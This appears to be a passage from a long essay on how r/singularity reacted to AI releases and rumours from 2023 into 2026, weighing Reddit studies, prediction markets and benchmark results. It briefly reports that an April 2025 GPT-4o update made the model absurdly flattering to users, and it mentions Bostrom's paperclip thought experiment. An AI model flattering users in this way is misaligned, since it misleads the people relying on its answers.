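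The releases are well documented, but reactions to them on r/singularity are harder to trace because most studies group the subreddit with other forums, and journalists tended to write about Reddit or Twitter as a whole.

### GPT-4

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, less than four months after ChatGPT. Expectations were already unrealistically high. A chart widely shared online showed GPT-3's 175 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts during training) as a small dot beside an enormous circle for GPT-4's supposed 100 trillion. In a January interview, Altman dismissed the figure and said people were "begging to be disappointed".

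GPT-4 probably didn't disappoint most r/singularity members when it came out in March 2023. OpenAI kept the model's size secret but reported that it scored around the top tenth of candidates on a simulated bar exam, where the earlier model behind ChatGPT had scored around the bottom tenth. Within days, Microsoft researchers with early access published a paper saying they saw "sparks" of AGI in GPT-4. By the end of the month, the signatories of a public letter had called for a six-month pause in training anything more powerful.

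Qi and colleagues found more positive than negative comments on the forum, which is still the best evidence of its mood in these months. Their figure combines comments from before and after GPT-4, so it doesn't show whether the release improved the mood. Their results by topic are more informative, though they cover all the forums together. Comments about AGI and the GPT models were more often positive than negative, while comments about machine consciousness, OpenAI as a business, and jobs were more often negative. People could evidently be impressed by what the model did and still dislike what it might lead to.

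Some comments that the study quotes without naming the forum show how quickly attention moved on. One person had tried AutoGPT, a program that makes GPT-4 prompt itself through a series of tasks, and found that asking GPT-4 directly worked better, though they thought the idea had potential. Another was already wondering, less than three months after GPT-4's release, whether GPT-5 would be an entirely new system or an upgrade.

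### The LK-99 superconductor

The great excitement of that summer was about a possible superconductor rather than AI. On 22 July 2023 a South Korean team claimed that LK-99, a compound of lead, copper, phosphorus and oxygen, conducted electricity without resistance at room temperature and normal pressure. Known superconductors need extreme cold or enormous pressure. One that worked in ordinary conditions could have improved power grids and computers, so the claim appealed to people who hope for technological abundance. According to *Replication and study of anomalies in LK-99* (2023), the team's evidence included a video of a sample partly floating above a magnet and a sharp drop in resistance at about 400 kelvin (127 °C).

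Few people following the story could judge any of this. Read argued in *Notes on it's so over/we're so back* that they enjoyed it mainly as a drama, with feuding scientists, amateurs cooking the material at home and a new twist every day. Opinion swung from "it's so over" to "we're so back" with each paper or video. Read compared the swings to the "bullwhip effect" in supply chains, in which a few extra orders at a shop lead to a much larger change at the factory because every supplier in between overreacts. Social media rewards the same overreaction, since a post saying that a new measurement slightly changes the odds gets less attention than one saying that everything is over. Read's examples come from Twitter and a podcast's subreddit, so we can only infer that r/singularity, where both phrases were favourites, behaved the same way.

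Prediction markets, where people bet on future events, showed how far belief in LK-99 rose and fell. The price of a bet can be read as a probability, so a contract that pays a dollar if LK-99 works and costs 45 cents implies a 45% chance. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 8/28/23* (2023) reported that several markets had reached at least 40% before falling to between 5% and 10%. The post called the traders dumb for ever having believed in LK-99, because the best physicists its author knew had been sceptical throughout.

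LK-99's failure doesn't prove the traders wrong, since something with a 45% chance fails more often than not. The traders' backgrounds are better evidence. On the play-money site Manifold, the largest bets against LK-99 came from people with strong forecasting records or a reputation for careful argument, and the largest bets in favour came from people with neither. Excitement had apparently pushed the price higher than the evidence warranted, and too few sceptics had bothered to bet against it.

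Scientific American described two weeks of unrestrained enthusiasm on social media, which ended as physicists elsewhere checked the claims. *Replication and study of anomalies in LK-99* traced the strange measurements to an impurity, copper sulphide, whose structure changes with temperature. The samples had shown some of the behaviour the team reported, but they weren't superconductors.

### "AGI has been achieved internally"

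On 18 September 2023 an anonymous Twitter account called Jimmy Apples posted that AGI had been "achieved internally", which readers took to mean inside OpenAI. According to The Algorithmic Bridge's *AGI Has Been Achieved Internally*, a newsletter essay written shortly afterwards, most people didn't believe the claim. Some thought it might be true because the account had predicted GPT-4's release date and had mentioned Gobi, an unannounced OpenAI model, months before the news site The Information reported on it.

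About a week later, Altman wrote the same sentence in a comment on r/singularity. DailyAI reported that he soon edited the comment to say that he was "just memeing", that his readers had "no chill", and that a real announcement would not come in a Reddit comment. An OpenAI researcher continued the joke by posting an AI-generated picture of the company's offices overflowing with paperclips. The picture referred to a thought experiment by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in which an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips destroys humanity for raw material.

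The Algorithmic Bridge described reactions ranging from annoyance and worry to ecstasy, and DailyAI found many people on Reddit and Twitter accusing Altman of trolling. Nobody seems to have counted how many r/singularity members took the comment literally. Some of the annoyed readers probably understood the joke and thought the head of OpenAI shouldn't be making it. But Altman's edit suggests that enough people took it seriously, or seemed likely to, that he wanted to correct it.

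The argument over the leaker continued on LessWrong, where Jorterder (2023) called the account a credible insider in a post on 28 September, *Jimmy Apples, source of the rumor that OpenAI has achieved AGI internally*. Readers voted the post down to minus six. One reply said that the account's successful predictions either rested on shaky evidence, because it deleted its posts every few months, or could be explained by a trick familiar among sports fans on Twitter.

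The trick is presumably to make many predictions and leave up only the right one. An account could name a different release date every day for thirty days and later delete the twenty-nine that were wrong, so that visitors see only the correct forecast. The reply also mentioned a false claim that the account's admirers had overlooked, that GPT-5 had finished training with 125 trillion parameters in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT came out.

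Gobi is harder to dismiss, because a code name can't be guessed by trying many possibilities, as a date can. The account may well have had a source at OpenAI. But a person can learn a project's name from office gossip without knowing what the project can do, and the claim about AGI required much better access. Readers who trusted that enormous claim had no way to check it and were relying on the account's record on small, checkable facts.

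The episode shows that Altman, the head of OpenAI, knew what r/singularity was talking about and expected its members to recognise a rumour from one sentence. He was familiar with Reddit, having run the company for eight days in 2014. But his comment is weak evidence that the forum had any influence at OpenAI. He and other executives held a formal question session with Reddit users the following autumn on r/ChatGPT instead. The joke gave members a reason to think that important people were reading, which may have made them readier to look for hints in what those people wrote next.

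The Algorithmic Bridge argued that if OpenAI announced AGI in earnest, outsiders would lack both an agreed definition and the access needed to test the claim. The essay therefore proposed forecasting when a sufficiently influential person would first claim AGI with strong evidence, and predicted that Altman would do so soon. The date of an announcement is easier to observe than the arrival of AGI, but it also depends on what the company stands to gain or lose.

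### The OpenAI board crisis and Q*

Two months later, on 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board gave the forum a real mystery when it dismissed Altman, saying only that he had not been consistently candid with it. Almost all of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. On 22 November Reuters reported that several researchers had written to the board before the dismissal about a powerful discovery. The report connected the letter with a project called Q* (pronounced "Q-star"), which could solve maths problems at the level of primary-school pupils.

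The chatbots of 2023 were unreliable even at primary-school arithmetic. They were good at producing plausible text, but a mathematical problem has one right answer, and reaching it usually takes several correct steps. A method that made a model dependable at easy problems might work on hard ones with more computing power. The story also offered a tidy explanation for the dismissal: the board had seen something frightening and tried to stop it.

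That explanation didn't hold up. In March 2024 OpenAI published the conclusions of a law firm's review, which found that the dismissal resulted from a breakdown in trust and not from worries about safety or the pace of development. But the project was real. Reuters reported in July 2024 that Q* was the earlier name of Strawberry, the reasoning project that led to o1. People who believed in Q* had therefore recognized an important new technique, though it did not amount to AGI or explain the board's decision.

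Members were still interested in the crisis the following spring, when the "Found Ilya" joke about OpenAI's missing chief scientist was on the forum's front page. The joke doesn't show whether the events had made them more hopeful or more afraid.

### Sora, GPT-4o and the wait for GPT-5

OpenAI showed its video generator Sora on 15 February 2024. It could produce up to a minute of fairly coherent video from a written description, when most rival systems managed a few seconds. Few people had expected anything as good so soon. The public couldn't use it until December, so for ten months most people judged Sora by clips that OpenAI had chosen or made.

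GPT-4o followed on 13 May. In the demonstration it held a spoken conversation with hardly any delay, reacted to tone of voice and described what a phone's camera showed. OpenAI also made it available to free users. But on English text and code it only matched GPT-4 Turbo, the company's best existing model. People hoping for GPT-5 could therefore point out that it wasn't much cleverer, even if it could delight those who wanted a computer to talk to. Most paying users waited until September for the new voice feature.

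GPT-5 still had not appeared by the end of the year. The wait was not unusual for OpenAI, which had taken 33 months to get from GPT-3 to GPT-4. But most of r/singularity's members were newcomers. Many had seen ChatGPT and GPT-4 arrive within four months of each other and had never waited through a normal gap between major models. To them, a year and a half without a successor could easily look as if progress had stopped.

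In November 2024 the press reported that Orion, OpenAI's next large model, was improving on GPT-4 by less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Altman replied on Twitter that "there is no wall". He had also called AGI "achievable with current hardware" in the question session on Reddit that autumn. Tangermann, in *Sam Altman Says AGI Is "Achievable With Current Hardware"*, thought this statement nearly empty because Altman didn't specify the hardware, and compared it with Elon Musk's old promise that Tesla's cars already had the equipment to drive themselves. The article also noted that OpenAI's value to investors depended on such optimism.

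In these arguments, "plateau" could mean either that making models larger and training them on more text was bringing smaller gains, or that AI as a whole had stopped improving. The reports about Orion were decent evidence for the first claim. The second would follow from the first only if there were no other way to make models better.

Forum activity gives some support to the idea of a lull. Pessianzadeh and colleagues, of Drexel University, counted posts about generative AI in 39 subreddits, including r/singularity. The count spiked around GPT-4 and other major announcements of 2023. It fluctuated without a lasting rise through early 2024, despite strong new models from Anthropic and Meta, then grew sharply from the end of 2024. People can post a lot when they are disappointed, so the count measures interest better than mood.

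### o1 and o3

OpenAI released a preview of o1 on 12 September 2024. Earlier models began answering at once, but OpenAI trained o1 to write out a long chain of reasoning first, using trial and error with rewards for correct results. It found that o1 did better the longer it was allowed to think. OpenAI reported that GPT-4o solved 13% of the problems on a qualifying exam for the International Mathematical Olympiad, while its new reasoning model solved 83%. This was the other way to make models better, and it helped most with mathematics, science and programming, where a computer can often check an answer. It helped much less with ordinary writing, so people who used chatbots mainly for prose had less reason to be impressed.

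The full version of o1 came out in early December. A few days later, the OpenAI employee Vahid Kazemi wrote that in his opinion the company had already achieved AGI and that o1 made this clearer (Al-Sibai, *OpenAI Employee Says They've "Already Achieved AGI"*). He conceded that its models were not better than every person at every task. This time an employee was making the claim under his own name about a model that anyone could pay to use, so the disagreement was mostly about the definition of AGI, which readers could not settle by trying o1 themselves.

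On 20 December OpenAI announced o3, a stronger model of the same kind, but did not yet release it. The result that attracted most attention was its score on ARC-AGI, a test that the AI researcher François Chollet designed in 2019 to measure how well a system learns something new from very little evidence. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of small grids made of coloured squares. The same hidden rule, such as filling each enclosed area with yellow, turns the first grid of every pair into the second. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid, getting every square right. Most people find the puzzles fairly easy. Because each puzzle has its own rule, remembering the answers to old ones should be of little use.

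GPT-3 scored 0% on the ARC-AGI puzzles in 2020, and GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024. o3 scored 75.7% within the organisers' limit on computing costs, and 87.5% when it used about 172 times as much computing. The best general models had gained five percentage points in four years, and o3 added at least seventy in a few months. Its results came about six weeks after the reports that progress was hitting a wall.

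The name of the test encouraged people to read the score as a measure of how close AGI was. Chollet called the result a breakthrough but denied that o3 was AGI, since it still failed some puzzles that people solve at a glance. OpenAI had also trained o3 on many of the test's public practice puzzles. They are meant for that purpose, but GPT-4o had no such preparation, so comparing the two scores somewhat overstates o3's improvement. Chollet had also designed the test to measure efficient learning, whereas o3 needed an enormous amount of computing to reach its higher score on puzzles that people can solve by hand.

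There is no separate measurement of r/singularity's mood in the days after the o3 announcement. The Drexel team's count of posts began its steepest rise around then, but the rise continued into spring 2025, after several other releases, so it can't all be due to o3.

### Results minus expectations

If mood depends on surprise, we can write it as the result minus the expectation. Suppose members rate models out of 100. They expect the next model to score 50 and it scores 70, so the mood is +20. Impressed, they expect the following model to gain another 20 points and score 90. It scores 80, so the mood is −10 even though the model is 10 points better than the last one.

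If people expect each gain to match the last, their mood depends on whether progress speeds up or slows down. Models that improved by 10 points every time would stop exciting them after the first few. Long waits make disappointment more likely, because people expect more from a model that took two years than from one that took six months. This could explain why talk of a plateau grew while people waited for GPT-5, even though the models they were using kept improving. It also fits the reaction to o3, which arrived when reports about Orion had lowered expectations.

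The formula fails for rumours, however. It implies that a rumour should make people gloomier, because it raises expectations without producing any result, but LK-99 and the first reports of Q* seem to have done the opposite. The formula can be fixed by assuming that people also react when their expectations change. Suppose members expect a model to score 60, and a leak persuades them that it will score 90. Their mood rises by 30. The model then scores 70, and their mood falls by 20. The net change is +10, the same as it would have been without the leak. In this version, a false rumour has no lasting effect on mood, but it causes a celebration and a disappointment that wouldn't otherwise have happened.

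The theory is circular if the only evidence of high expectations is that people were disappointed, because it could then explain any reaction to any model. Testing it requires a record of what people expected beforehand. Prediction markets provide one for LK-99, and their prices rose and fell roughly as the revised account would predict. No comparable record exists of what r/singularity's members expected from GPT-4o and o1.

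The formula also assumes that everyone wants the result to be good. A person who fears for their job, or for humanity, may feel worse the more a model exceeds expectations. In a forum with both hopeful and fearful members, a spectacular release could increase both excitement and dread, and the average mood might hardly change.

### Two studies of Reddit opinion

The Drexel study comes closest to measuring these swings. Paid annotators, five per post, marked whether each of 2,690 posts expressed trust or distrust in generative AI or the companies that make it. The researchers tested language models against these judgements and used the best one to label the full collection of about 230,000 posts, dating from ChatGPT's release to June 2025. It found trust in 31% of them, distrust in 26%, both in 1% and neither in 41%.

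The share of posts expressing trust rose in the middle of 2023, after the releases of GPT-4 and Meta's Llama 2. Distrust spiked around Dev Day, OpenAI's conference for software developers, on 6 November 2023. Drexel University's *What Do People Really Think About Generative AI?*, which announced the study, calls the increases in trust modest. Trust remained slightly more common than distrust throughout.

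The spike in distrust around Dev Day, when OpenAI announced a cheaper model that could handle much longer documents, fits the expectations account but could have had other causes. The figures are monthly, and OpenAI's board also dismissed Altman in November 2023. The annotators' instructions covered AI companies as well as their products, so a post complaining about OpenAI's management would have counted as distrust. ChatGPT also had a serious outage two days after the conference. Either event could have produced the spike without anyone being disappointed by the new model.

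The rise in trust doesn't fit perfectly either, because a pleasant surprise should be strongest in the first days after a release, and the researchers place the increase in mid-2023, some months after GPT-4 came out. Personal experience was by far the most common reason users gave for trusting or distrusting the model. People may have come to trust it gradually, by using it for their work, and lost trust when it let them down. The two posts that the paper reproduces as examples of distrust are complaints about a product and have little to do with hopes for AGI. In one, a user complains that GPT-4 had suddenly become slow and kept failing with an error, and in the other, that it no longer followed instructions.

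The study is even less informative about r/singularity, which supplied 9,111 posts, or 4% of the total, while r/ChatGPT supplied nearly half. If the proportion of trusting posts on r/singularity had risen by 25 percentage points in a month, the overall figure would have risen by only about one point. The researchers also kept only 12% of r/singularity's posts, compared with 27% of those on r/ChatGPT. They dropped posts with no body text, which excluded bare links and many memes, and kept only those containing a word from a list of AI products and related terms. The list didn't include "AGI" or "singularity".

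The model probably also missed most expressions of ambivalence, which the paper treats as rare. When the researchers checked it against human annotators, it found only about 15% of the posts that people had marked as expressing both trust and distrust. Members of the forum can express admiration for a model and fear of its successor in the same sentence, so the omission matters.

In a second study, covering a longer period, Raghupathi, Ren and Kulkarni analysed 28,819 Reddit comments about AI from March 2015 to May 2024. They used VADER, a program that scores text from −1 to +1 using a list of words rated for emotion. The average score fell steadily from +0.320 in 2015 to +0.053 in 2024, and the share of negative comments rose from 31.9% before ChatGPT's release to 35.1% after it. The researchers suggest that direct experience of powerful AI makes people more worried.

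The evidence is too weak to show that good results can lower the mood by themselves, which would be a serious problem for the expectations account. The share of negative comments rose by only about three percentage points, and a before-and-after comparison can't separate ChatGPT's effect from other changes. The main themes in the data were facial recognition, biased algorithms, AI ethics and misinformation, so much of the sample seems to come from arguments about the misuse of AI rather than from people waiting for the next model. The paper's abstract also calls the chatbot of November 2022 "ChatGPT 5.2", the number of a model that OpenAI released three years later, so the paper may not have been edited carefully.

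Like the Drexel study, this one gives no separate result for r/singularity, and its data stop before o1 and o3. It also describes a different kind of change, a nine-year decline in mood. If people adjust their expectations after each disappointment, their mood should recover, so surprise alone seems unlikely to explain the decline. A change in who was commenting is at least as likely an explanation. In 2015, Reddit users who wrote about AI had to be fairly interested in it, but by 2024 the subject had also reached people who had never wanted to hear about it.

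## 2025: high expectations, the GPT-5 disappointment and the recovery

The year began with rumours that OpenAI had secretly built AGI or was about to build superintelligence. On 20 January 2025 Altman complained that "Twitter hype is out of control again". He wrote that OpenAI had not built AGI and would not release it the following month, and told his followers to cut their expectations "100x". *Sam Altman tells AI fans to lower their expectations as rumors swirl* (Nolan, 2025) attributed the rumours to hints from OpenAI's own employees and to an argument by the writer Gwern Branwen. Altman had encouraged such talk himself earlier that month, when he wrote that the company was confident it knew how to build AGI.

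Branwen argued that a new reasoning model like o1 can work on a hard problem until it finds the answer, and that its successful attempts can then be used to train its successor. The successor would solve harder problems and supply better training material for the model after that. Branwen compared the gains with those of AlphaGo, the program that learned to beat the best human Go players, and speculated that o4 or o5 might automate the rest of AI research. This is close to Good's intelligence explosion, but with a specific mechanism. Like o1's training, that mechanism works best where a computer can check the answer, and a research plan is much harder to check than a maths problem. Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher who also tried to calm the rumours, wrote that plenty of research problems remained unsolved.

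Nolan was describing Twitter, and nobody seems to have recorded how many r/singularity members believed any of this.

### DeepSeek R1

On the day of Altman's post, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that roughly matched OpenAI's o1 on many tests. OpenAI had first shown o1 only four months earlier. DeepSeek let anyone download and run R1, offered a free app, and showed users the model's chain of reasoning, which OpenAI kept hidden.

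The press reported that R1 had cost about six million dollars. That figure covered one training run of the model R1 was built on and left out experiments, salaries and chips. In *GPT-5: The Reverse DeepSeek Moment* (2025), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz listed the figure among the reasons people overrated R1, along with the attractive app and R1's novel style. He thought R1 was good but well behind the best American models.

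R1 was relevant to arguments that r/singularity members had been having for years. Some feared that one company would end up controlling AGI, and a strong model that anybody can copy makes this less likely. This was only partly reassuring, because the full R1 was far too big for a home computer and most people used it through DeepSeek's app. R1 also suggested that caution at one company would not delay AGI by much, because a competitor could reproduce a leading technique within months. That was good news for members who wanted AGI soon, but not for those who wanted more time for safety research.

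The closest thing to a measurement of r/singularity's mood is a study of other subreddits. *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (Rahimzadeh, Zhauniarovich and Zannettou, 2026) covers 668,063 posts from 20 subreddits devoted to particular AI companies and their products, such as r/ChatGPT and r/ClaudeAI. It used a language model to label each post's attitude to the AI system it mentioned, then compared the periods before and after each major release. After R1's release, the share of negative posts about DeepSeek rose by 16 percentage points and the share of positive posts fell by 8, the worst result for any release in the study.

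This does not mean people thought R1 was a bad model, as posts that compared it with its rivals were the most favourable. The number of posts in the comparison grew from 119 to 2,253, so nearly all the later ones came from a new and much larger group of people. Many complained that they couldn't use R1 because DeepSeek's servers kept failing under the demand. Others had found that the model refused to discuss politically sensitive subjects.

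### The wait for GPT-5

OpenAI had meanwhile postponed GPT-5 more than once. According to *GPT-5 Takeoff Encounters Turbulence*, the Wall Street Journal reported a delay in December 2024, and in February Altman offered GPT-4.5 as a stopgap. GPT-4.5 was the finished version of Orion, the model whose modest gains had started the talk of a wall. In April Altman announced a further delay and released o3 and o4-mini instead. That month, a group of forecasters also published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which superintelligence arrives within about three years.

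By August people had been waiting 29 months for GPT-5, and Altman was no longer asking them to expect less. He told journalists that he never wanted to go back from GPT-5 to an older model, and compared it to the first iPhone with a high-resolution screen. Field (2025) also recalled in *GPT-5 failed the hype test* that Altman posted a picture of the Death Star, the planet-destroying space station from *Star Wars*, the night before the launch. One Twitter user wrote that it felt like Christmas Eve.

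### The launch

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. It combined a fast model for easy questions, a slower one that reasoned before answering, and a router that chose between them. Until then, users had picked a model from a confusing menu, and many had never tried a reasoning model. The router was supposed to give them one whenever their question needed it.

The presentation went badly. *OpenAI rolls out GPT-5 and GPT-5 Thinking to >1B users worldwide* (2025), from the automated social media digest AI News, reported that one chart had a taller bar for 52.8% than for 69.1%. Altman also admitted that the router had been out of action for part of the first day and that GPT-5 had "seemed way dumber" as a result (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025).

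GPT-5 was hard to judge even when its router worked. The business professor Ethan Mollick found that the router treated one of his requests as easy about two times in three. Two people could therefore ask "GPT-5" the same question, get answers from different models and form opposite opinions. The benchmark results below mostly show the reasoning version at its best. They come from AI News, except for Grok 4's ARC-AGI scores.

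| Test | GPT-5 | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, tiers 1–3 (very hard mathematics) | 24.8% | a new record |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing real software) | 74.9% | about level with Claude Opus 4.1 |
| ARC-AGI-1 (coloured-grid puzzles) | 65.7% | Grok 4, 66.7% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (a harder set) | 9.9% | Grok 4, about 16% |
| SimpleBench (trick questions that need common sense) | 56.7% | fifth place, ahead of o3 |

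The ARC-AGI-1 score was also lower than the 75.7% that o3 reached in December, although that early version used far more computing power per puzzle.

Testers disagreed too. Mowshowitz collected dozens of first reactions in *GPT-5s Are Alive*. The economist Tyler Cowen found GPT-5 much better than o3 on his subjects. The mathematician Daniel Litt saw little or no improvement in mathematics, though he thought its web search was much better. The chip analyst Dylan Patel still preferred Claude. Mowshowitz himself thought the reasoning version clearly improved on o3, while the default version wasn't noticeably smarter than GPT-4o in ordinary use. For the large majority who used ChatGPT for free, even occasional access to the reasoning version was a real gain. The enthusiasts who argue about AI online gained least because they had been using o3 for months.

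A researcher quoted in *Slaughterhouse GPT-5* (Krietzberg, 2025) called the model "a disappointment relative to what people were expecting", as one would expect if mood depends on surprise. For example, GPT-5 beat o3 on SimpleBench, but it had been rumoured to score around 90%, and its actual score was described as "poor" in a popular Reddit thread.

### Had progress stalled?

Many people concluded from the launch that the method behind these models was reaching its limits and that AGI must be a long way off. GPT-3 and GPT-4 had each been a great leap over the model before, so people expected another from GPT-5. After 29 months and billions of dollars, OpenAI, the best-known company in the field, had produced something only a little better than o3. "We are seeing the plateau", the machine learning researcher François Fleuret wrote on Twitter, adding that it applied to everyone. According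 to Mowshowitz, some people in Washington were soon acting as if they no longer had to worry about AGI.

The usual reply was that GPT-5 should be compared with GPT-4. OpenAI had released GPT-4o, o1 and o3 in between, and most of the improvement had arrived with them, so GPT-5 was a small step from o3 but a very large one from GPT-4. If OpenAI had named o3 GPT-5, few people would have talked of a stall. On the ten-part test of AGI by Hendrycks and colleagues, GPT-5 scored about twice as high as GPT-4.

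This reply shows that AI had improved enormously since 2023, which hardly anyone denied, but not that it was still improving as fast in the summer of 2025. Judging that requires comparing gains per month. In the invented example, GPT-5 scores 35 points higher than GPT-4, released 29 months earlier, a gain of about 1.2 points a month. It scores 5 points higher than o3, released to the public less than four months earlier, a gain of about 1.3 points a month. On those figures, progress had not slowed. But OpenAI had announced o3 in December, and counting from then gives only about 0.7 points a month. One launch is too little evidence to choose between these rates, let alone to show that progress had ended.

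A second reply was that GPT-5 was not a test of whether bigger models were still worth building. The research group Epoch AI suggested that OpenAI had stopped using about a hundred times more computing power for each numbered generation. Altman said the company could have made another giant model, but had too few chips to serve many of the people who would want to use it. Sceptics could fairly answer that GPT-4.5 was a much bigger model and had not impressed people much either.

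But GPT-4.5 was not a reasoning model, and most of the previous year's gains had come from reasoning. Within days of GPT-5's launch, OpenAI announced that another of its systems would have placed sixth against the human contestants at the International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming competition for school pupils. AI News' *Special RL is all you need?* noted that such systems could do little in these contests two years earlier. The announcement got much less attention than GPT-5, which hundreds of millions of people could try.

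### Grief for GPT-4o

OpenAI also removed GPT-4o and several other models from ChatGPT without warning on the day it launched GPT-5. This caused a different complaint, though the press often treated the two as one. Tangermann's *GPT-5 Users Say It Seriously Sucks*, for example, quoted a popular r/ChatGPT post titled "GPT-5 is horrible" and also raised the question of diminishing returns. But the post was about short replies, an irritating style and tighter limits on use, which are not evidence about how close anyone was to AGI.

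The two complaints also had different remedies. OpenAI could satisfy people who missed GPT-4o by restoring it, which it did for paying users within days, but those disappointed by GPT-5's abilities needed a better model. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quoted a post with 10,000 upvotes whose author said that GPT-4o "wasn't just a tool" and had helped them through anxiety and depression. Altman seemed surprised by how attached people were to the model.

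He had some reason to be, since users hadn't always liked GPT-4o. When OpenAI introduced it in May 2024, the share of posts about a gap between expectations and reality rose by 19 percentage points, mainly because the voice and video features it had demonstrated weren't yet available. This was the largest change in any theme that Rahimzadeh and colleagues measured. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) recounts that an update in April 2025 made the model flatter its users so absurdly that many called it unusable. Even so, some users mourned the model's loss four months later.

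People complained about losing GPT-4o for different reasons. Rahimzadeh and colleagues found that some had lost a companion, while others had writing or programming routines that stopped working. One r/ChatGPT user insisted that GPT-4o was better at creative work. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) interprets the campaign to save the model as grief over a lost attachment rather than a rational judgement about lost abilities, but this doesn't explain every complaint.

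*Three Years of r/ChatGPT* counted 4,898 posts on the forum in the week after GPT-5's launch, about five times the usual rate. Of these, 1,332 (27%) complained about the new version, the removal of GPT-4o or missing conversations. At least 406 of the complaints (30%) involved emotional support or attachment. The paper contrasts these 406 complaints with an OpenAI study in which under 2% of ChatGPT messages concerned companionship or emotional matters. The comparison exaggerates how unusual these users were, because people post when they are upset, and users who had lost a confidant had more reason to be upset than those who used ChatGPT for routine tasks.

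The change was even sharper on forums for people with AI companions. *Large Language Lovers* (2026) found that threads about model changes jumped immediately after GPT-5's release, and that members shared far fewer companion pictures, songs and introductions.

### How r/ChatGPT's concerns changed

The week of GPT-5's release was the peak of a trend that had begun more than a year earlier. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT*, a study from the University of California, Berkeley, analysed 137,154 posts from December 2022 to November 2025. Software identified recurring themes without a preset list, and a language model then marked which posts belonged to each theme. This let the researchers check whether a theme's share of posts changed direction near a major release.

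Two themes grew steadily from GPT-4o's release in May 2024 onward, using ChatGPT for emotional support or therapy and feeling attached to it. They attracted mostly different people. Only 364 posts belonged to both themes, out of more than 2,000 in each, and posts about attachment were much more likely to complain that the model had recently got worse. This makes sense, because someone fond of a particular character will notice changes that matter less to someone who wants advice and can accept it from a new model.

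Over the same three years, predictions about future AI and discussions of how language models represent knowledge became much less common on r/ChatGPT, while worries about privacy grew. The researchers see the decline in speculation as part of ChatGPT's change into an everyday product. Users of such a product can be furious about a new model without having any opinion about AGI. Journalists looking for "Reddit's" opinion usually went to r/ChatGPT, but its users' reaction to GPT-5 is a poor substitute for that of r/singularity's users.

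### Evidence from r/singularity

No study appears to have measured r/singularity's mood in August 2025. The Drexel data end in June, and the two longer studies don't cover the forum. The closest evidence is AI News, which summarised popular threads from r/singularity and several other subreddits in one list, without identifying each thread's subreddit.

Its lists for 7 and 8 August contain plenty of disappointment. In one thread, people mocked the charts and asked how the presenters could have missed the mistakes. In another, a commenter wondered whether an "AI winter", a long period of lost interest and funding, might be coming. Others defended the model as fast and good at programming. By the AI News edition of 8 August, most of the busiest threads were angry about the removed models, and several were clearly by ChatGPT subscribers threatening to cancel.

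The digest was written by software and sometimes presents jokes as serious analysis. It reported that one commenter considered GPT-5 "only 11% over 4.5", and that others saw a 25% increase over GPT-4 as a possible sign of diminishing returns. These were almost certainly jokes about the version numbers, since five is 11% more than 4.5 and 25% more than four.

*Afternoon AI Roundup (08/23)*, another digest, appeared two weeks later and does name the forum for each thread. Its entry for r/singularity is about whether China would win the race in robotics. This suggests that members had other things to talk about by then, though one thread can't show that the disappointment was over.

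### Gemini 3, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2

In August the forecaster Daniel Eth, quoted by Mowshowitz, had suggested that if another company overtook GPT-5, people might stop saying that AI had hit a wall and start saying that OpenAI had lost its lead.

Google released Gemini 3 on 18 November 2025. It scored 31.1% on ARC-AGI-2, compared with 9.9% for GPT-5 three months before. A slower version, Deep Think, scored 45.1% at about $77 a puzzle. On MathArena Apex, a set of hard problems from that year's mathematics competitions, Gemini 3 scored 23%, while other leading models scored about 1%. The problems were newer than its training data, so it could not simply have memorised the answers.

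AI News' *Google account is all you need?* (2025) again pooled r/singularity with other forums, but the tone had clearly changed. People called the numbers "insane", and some suspected the leaked results were too good to be real. One commenter thought people might have to reconsider when AGI would arrive. Someone asked whether ordinary users would notice any difference, given how GPT-5 had turned out. Commenters in several threads compared Gemini 3 with OpenAI's latest model and concluded that Google was now ahead, much as Eth had imagined.

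Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 six days later. In December METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, estimated the model's time horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, meaning it would succeed about half the time on software tasks that take a skilled person that long. METR had put GPT-5 at a little over two hours. An r/ClaudeAI thread, which *AI Uncensored* listed among the week's main Reddit stories, called this the biggest jump ever, though its title didn't mention METR's margin of error. The margin was very wide, from under two hours to over twenty, because METR had few tasks long enough to test such a model properly.

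OpenAI itself recovered in stages. GPT-5.1, released in November, had a warmer tone. Rahimzadeh and colleagues found that it improved the mood on the company forums mostly because old complaints died down, with little new enthusiasm. GPT-5.2 followed on 11 December. OpenAI reported that it scored 52.9% on ARC-AGI-2, more than five times GPT-5's result in August, so GPT-5's shortcomings did not reflect a general halt in progress.

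The mood improved more towards some companies than others. On the forums that Rahimzadeh and colleagues studied, the share of posts about OpenAI's models that were negative rose from 27% in late 2022 to 46% in late 2025. For Anthropic's models it fell from 49% to 27% over the last two of those years, helped by Claude Code, a programming tool that gave people an obvious use for each new release. Someone who followed only ChatGPT could have ended 2025 in a worse mood than they began it, but r/singularity's members followed all the companies, so they had more chances to be impressed. Around 27 December one of them asked the others about a suggestion by Chollet, the designer of ARC-AGI, that its sixth or seventh version would be the last test AI would beat before real AGI.

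## 2026: rapid progress, jobs and the claim that the singularity has begun

On 31 December 2025 an r/singularity member posted a correction to claims that AI had solved a number of Erdős problems in the previous couple of weeks. Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who died in 1996, left more than a thousand open questions. Specialists have tried for decades to solve some of them, while others stayed open mainly because few people had tried them, so a solution by a model can be a major achievement or a minor one. A similar claim had already embarrassed enthusiasts in October 2025, when an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had solved ten of the problems. The model had only found solutions that mathematicians had already published.

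The automated digest that listed the correction does not report replies reliably, so only the title can be trusted. The correction was sensible but went out of date within months.

### From Erdős problems to the Riemann hypothesis

Around 9 April, a popular thread reported that an internal OpenAI model had solved five more Erdős problems. Generative AI Newsroom's *r/singularity 24h High-Signal Summary* (2026), one of its software-written daily digests, noted that the thread linked to a paper. Two weeks earlier, Generative AI Newsroom had highlighted a thread about how much better models did on the USA Mathematical Olympiad in 2026 than in 2025.

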